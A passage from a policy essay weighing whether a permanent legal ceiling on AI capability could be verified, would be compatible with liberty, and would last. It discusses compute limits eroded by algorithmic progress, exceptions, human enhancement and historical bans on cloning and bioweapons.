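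Miotti has the better argument on verification, at least for large data centres. The chip supply chain is narrow, and Scher and colleagues show in detail how inspectors could use it. In January Amodei thought even a substantial slowdown was untenable, but by November he was asking for laws to slow the most advanced AI and praising a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents. An agreement to slow AI development would need many of the same inspectors as an agreement to stop it.

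Amodei's argument is stronger on whether governments would agree. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government refused to back Sobel's bill even though more than 70 MPs and peers had asked it to. Miotti acknowledges that Washington has little interest in international cooperation. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but could delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

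Miotti compares enforcing a ceiling on AI to controlling nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. But several countries acquired them despite the treaty against their spread. Scher and colleagues note that a ban on superintelligence would have to work better than that treaty, since a single failure could be fatal. A ceiling meant to protect human standing could tolerate a few violations, because one illegal machine wouldn't put a whole profession out of work or take over a government's decisions. Such a ceiling might therefore be easier to enforce well enough, though countries might be harder to persuade to join it.

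### The cost to liberty

A ceiling adopted to protect self-government could threaten it. Under the draft agreement, officials could question scientists about their work, forbid them to publish or teach certain ideas, and monitor where they work. The United States and China could amend the agreement without the consent of the other members. People elsewhere would then have no say over the rules, as with a ban that one country imposed alone.

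Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its orders, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and keep some nuclear research secret. Inspectors work permanently at US nuclear power stations, and US slaughterhouses can't operate without an inspector present, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes the country less free.

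This is a good answer for the inspection of data centres, which affects few people and could be supervised by courts. It is weaker for the research bans, because a rule against an idea is harder to define than a rule against a data centre. A mathematician who found a faster way to train AI might not know the work was illegal until afterwards. The comparison with a private superintelligence also helps only if the machine would be that powerful. Secret inspections and research bans would be hard to justify for a ceiling that stopped machines only slightly better than people.

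Controls inside the chips would let whoever renewed the licences shut down another country's AI, including systems that its hospitals and banks relied on. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could withhold a licence would reduce that power, but would also make real violations slower to stop.

According to Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first. He thinks a ban that lasts until there is such proof would require an official institution to build it. Governments, which already have armies and police forces, would then control superintelligence too. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

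A permanent ceiling avoids Ball's problem, because nobody would be allowed to build the machine. But it would require surveillance for as long as anyone might want a better machine, whereas a conditional ban could end surveillance once the danger had passed. If home computers became powerful enough to train such a machine, inspectors would have to monitor those too. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible, and think it would be wrong to try.

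## Whether a ceiling would last

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute, so home computers could one day train a banned machine even if chips stopped improving. A ceiling written as a compute limit would allow more capable machines every year, even if the law stayed the same.

### The same ability for less compute

According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute where Scher and colleagues work, the standard study found that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level of ability fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a fixed limit would permit

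3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

times as much effective compute after five years. In other words, a developer who obeyed the limit could do what would have taken 243 times the limit at the start.

To hold ability steady for five years, regulators would have to cut the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft to about 4 × 10²¹. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 75 times that much computation. The draft requires no approval below 10²² FLOP, so that threshold would have to fall too. Sixteen H100 chips, the most an owner could keep unregistered, would now need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Five years later, the same chips could train an equally capable model in three days.

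Recent estimates of the yearly gain are mostly higher and very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including gains from training after pretraining. MIRI found gains of 16 to 60 times a year among models from 2023 to 2025, and expected about 20 times for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Effective compute under a fixed limit after five years | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
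|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 32 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | Average from 2012 to 2023 | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 100,000 times | 2 years |
| 50 times | High end of Epoch AI's range | 312 million times | 1.2 years |

Extending the higher rates for five years would be unwise. At tenfold a year, a job that takes sixteen chips two years today would end up taking them ten minutes, which is hard to believe.

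A ceiling would probably slow these gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations in small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as training runs get bigger. By Epoch AI's account of the results, switching from an older design to the transformer, which today's language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny run and 26 in a run thirty times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that without growing compute, the improvement "would not have been nearly as large". If a ceiling stopped training runs from growing, the figure of 243 might therefore be too high.

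Better data would still make training more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The runs were small, but they suggest that a ban on research into training methods would miss much of the gain. To prevent that gain, the ban would also have to cover selecting and cleaning text, which publishers and search companies do for other reasons.

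Developers can also train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI describes a case in which this preserved 97% of the larger model's ability for about 3% of the compute. Under a ceiling, imitation would help more people reach the limit but not pass it, unless they had kept a copy of a model from before the ban.

Regulators could lower the limit every year, but they would have to guess by how much. If they cut it to a third each year for five years and the true yearly gain was twofold, the limit would end up about 8 times too strict. If the gain was tenfold, it would be about 400 times too loose. Regulators could correct the limit by testing the best models that developers had trained legally, but by then somebody might have published a model over the ceiling.

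### Gains after approval

Even if regulators lowered the limit at the right rate, a model could improve after they approved it. Its owners could connect it to a search engine or a laboratory robot, let it reason for longer, train it further on one skill, or have copies check each other's work.

More attempts can turn an occasional success into a reliable one if someone can check the answers. A model that finds a correct proof in 2% of attempts would have an 87% chance of finding at least one in 100 independent attempts. An inspector who allowed only one attempt per problem would think the model nearly useless. The real gain would be smaller because copies of a model tend to repeat the same mistakes, but inspectors would still have to decide how many attempts to allow when measuring a model's ability.

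Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test of GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. It built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A model's test score at release therefore depends partly on how much the testers spend.

Most of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came from work done after pretraining, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, and longer reasoning is becoming more affordable. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Owners of an approved model could use that extra capacity without training anything.

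Legislators could set the ceiling some way below human level to leave room for gains from later tools, but nobody in 2027 can know what tools will exist in 2035. It would be better to make each approval expire after a year and retest the model with the latest tools, though this would work only for models whose weights the company had not published.

### Exceptions and emergencies

Scher and colleagues' draft already allows exceptions in fields such as medicine, and each request for one would look reasonable on its own. A children's hospital that wanted a model 5% more capable than the law allowed could name the patients it would help, while the harm to human standing from one more model would be too small to notice. But if each exception became the starting point for the next, fifteen 5% increases would double the permitted ability (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1).

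In an emergency, officials would have even less time to resist lifting the ceiling. If an epidemic were killing thousands of people a day and a more capable model might find a vaccine, few governments would refuse to build the model. Temporary measures also often outlast their deadlines. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament still renews it annually. An exception to the ceiling would be harder to end than a tax, because the model would still exist after the epidemic ended.

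A rival's breach would create similar pressure, and even a false report of one might do so. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China halted but nobody made other countries join them, the next competitor might need a couple of years. A government that discovered a breach would have to decide quickly whether to punish it or copy it, and its own AI companies would probably recommend copying it.

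Exceptions don't always spread, though. In 2015 Britain let doctors replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA, so daughters born this way can pass the change on to their children. The government accepted that the change could be inherited but defined "genetic modification" to exclude it. Critics predicted that designer babies would follow, but ten years later British law still forbade doctors to edit the rest of the DNA in an embryo intended for pregnancy.

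British law has forbidden scientists since 1990 to grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The limit lasted for decades although nothing decisive happens on day 14, but for most of that time nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. Scientists came close in 2016, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped the 14-day limit from its list of absolute prohibitions. A ceiling on AI would face similar pressure to loosen it from the first day, since developers could already exceed it.

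### When people become more capable

A ceiling defined by human ability would rise if people became more capable, as OpenAI accepts in its proposal. How far it rose would depend on whose ability legislators had chosen. Suppose that 1% of adults, including the most capable, took a drug that doubled their mental ability. A ceiling set at the median adult's ability would hardly move, and one set at the average would rise by a little over 1%. But a ceiling set at the most capable human's ability would double, and the other 99% of people would then live alongside machines twice as capable as the law previously allowed, with no increase in their own ability.

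AI could speed up human enhancement by helping to design drugs that improve thinking. More capable people would raise the limit, and the more capable machines allowed under it could then design better drugs. Genetic enhancement would be too slow to matter at first, since a child edited as an embryo in 2027 wouldn't be an adult until about 2045. Brain implants could arrive sooner, and a company could use one to connect a banned system to someone's brain and argue that the result was an enhanced person, not a machine.

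Bioconservatives would want to stop the ceiling from rising in this way. They could ban enhancement as well, as de Garis's Terrans would, but then the ceiling would last only as long as both bans did. Or they could fix the ceiling at the ability of unenhanced people in a particular year. If most people later chose enhancement, the fixed ceiling would keep machines far less able than most of the population to protect the few who had refused. Those few might deserve protection, but most voters would no longer have a personal reason to keep the rule.

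### A sudden jump

If a ceiling broke after many years, AI could improve much more suddenly than it would have without one. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose that the largest training run anyone could carry out grew at the same rate during five years under a ceiling, while methods improved threefold a year:

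2.5⁵ × 3⁵ ≈ 98 × 243 ≈ 24,000

The first developer to ignore the ceiling could then use about 24,000 times the effective compute of the largest training run possible when the ceiling began. Without a ceiling, developers would have reached that level by increasing effective compute 7.5 times each year, and people would have had some chance to notice problems along the way.

The usual reply is that governments can limit hardware too. If the largest possible training run stayed the same size, only the 243-fold gain from better methods would remain. If research limits also slowed improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the jump would be about 7.6-fold, or roughly one ordinary year's progress.

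A limit on hardware would burden people more than a limit on training. Hospitals and businesses would want more chips to run the models that the ceiling allowed, and the same chips can often train new models. Slowing the connections between chips would hinder training, but only until someone replaced the cables.

Some gains from better methods would also stay hidden until the ceiling broke. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a new design saves only 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers under a ceiling might dismiss that design as too small a gain to pursue. The first developer to try a large run again could then find several such improvements available.

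A conditional prohibition can end in stages, with regulators raising the limit a little and watching what happens. A permanent ceiling has no planned end, so if it ended, it would probably be in an emergency or a race. The jump in AI ability would also tend to be larger the longer the ceiling had lasted. Legislators could reduce this danger by writing rules for a gradual exit, but they would be admitting that the ceiling might not be permanent.

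### The record of other bans

Bans on human cloning, inherited genetic changes and biological weapons have at least partly held, though not always because of the law. They are evidence against the claim, often made by people who think a ceiling is hopeless, that bans on technology always fail.

In April 1997, two months after the news about Dolly the cloned sheep, the Council of Europe opened the Oviedo Convention for signature. It allows doctors to alter human genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and never with the aim of changing what descendants inherit. A protocol in 1998 added a ban on cloning human beings. About 30 countries have joined the convention. Britain found it too strict and Germany found it too lax, so neither signed.

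The United Nations failed to agree on a treaty banning human cloning. Almost every government wanted to ban cloning babies, but some refused to support a treaty unless it also banned cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration with no legal force, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity.

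Nobody is known to have cloned a child, but the declaration did little to prevent it. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts. Cloning a child might have taken hundreds of donated eggs and many failed pregnancies, and most people who want children have easier ways to have them.

Editing embryos was also impractical until 2012, when researchers showed that CRISPR, a tool taken from bacteria, could cut DNA at a chosen place. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines prohibited this but set no serious penalty. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

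The ban on inherited changes held while the work was difficult, but He broke it six years after the work became cheap. A compute limit could fail in the same way. But the ban recovered after scientists around the world condemned He, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment in the years that followed. Few people had much reason to, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. Interest is returning, though. In 2025 an American company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could safely prevent inherited disease.

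The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons, but it created no body to carry out inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, signed it, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug manufacturer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible.

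Other countries didn't abandon the treaty when they learned of the Soviet programme, and no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. These weapons are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them, and the strongest countries already had nuclear weapons. A secret stockpile was also of little use to the Soviet Union unless it fought a war. But the owner of a secret AI above the ceiling could use it every day to write software, trade shares or plan a negotiation, and outsiders might never learn where the work came from.

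| What helped a ban to hold | Cloning and embryo editing | Biological weapons | AI above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people want the banned thing | Yes | Yes, among governments | No |
| Something else meets most of the need | Fertility treatment and embryo screening | Other weapons | Specialised tools, in part |
| The work stays difficult | Cloning, yes; editing, no longer | In part | No, it gets cheaper every year |
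| One breach gives others little reason to follow | Yes | Mostly | No |
| A few suppliers control something essential | No | No | Yes, for now |

So some bans have lasted despite weak laws and serious breaches. A ceiling on AI would have one advantage over all of them, because TSMC and ASML control the supply of advanced chips, while no company had similar control over eggs or microbes. That could help a ceiling last for years, perhaps decades. But control over chips would become less useful as developers learned to do more with fewer of them, and people would still want what the ceiling forbade. These bans also provide little evidence about whether a ceiling could be permanent, because the oldest has been in force for only about fifty years.
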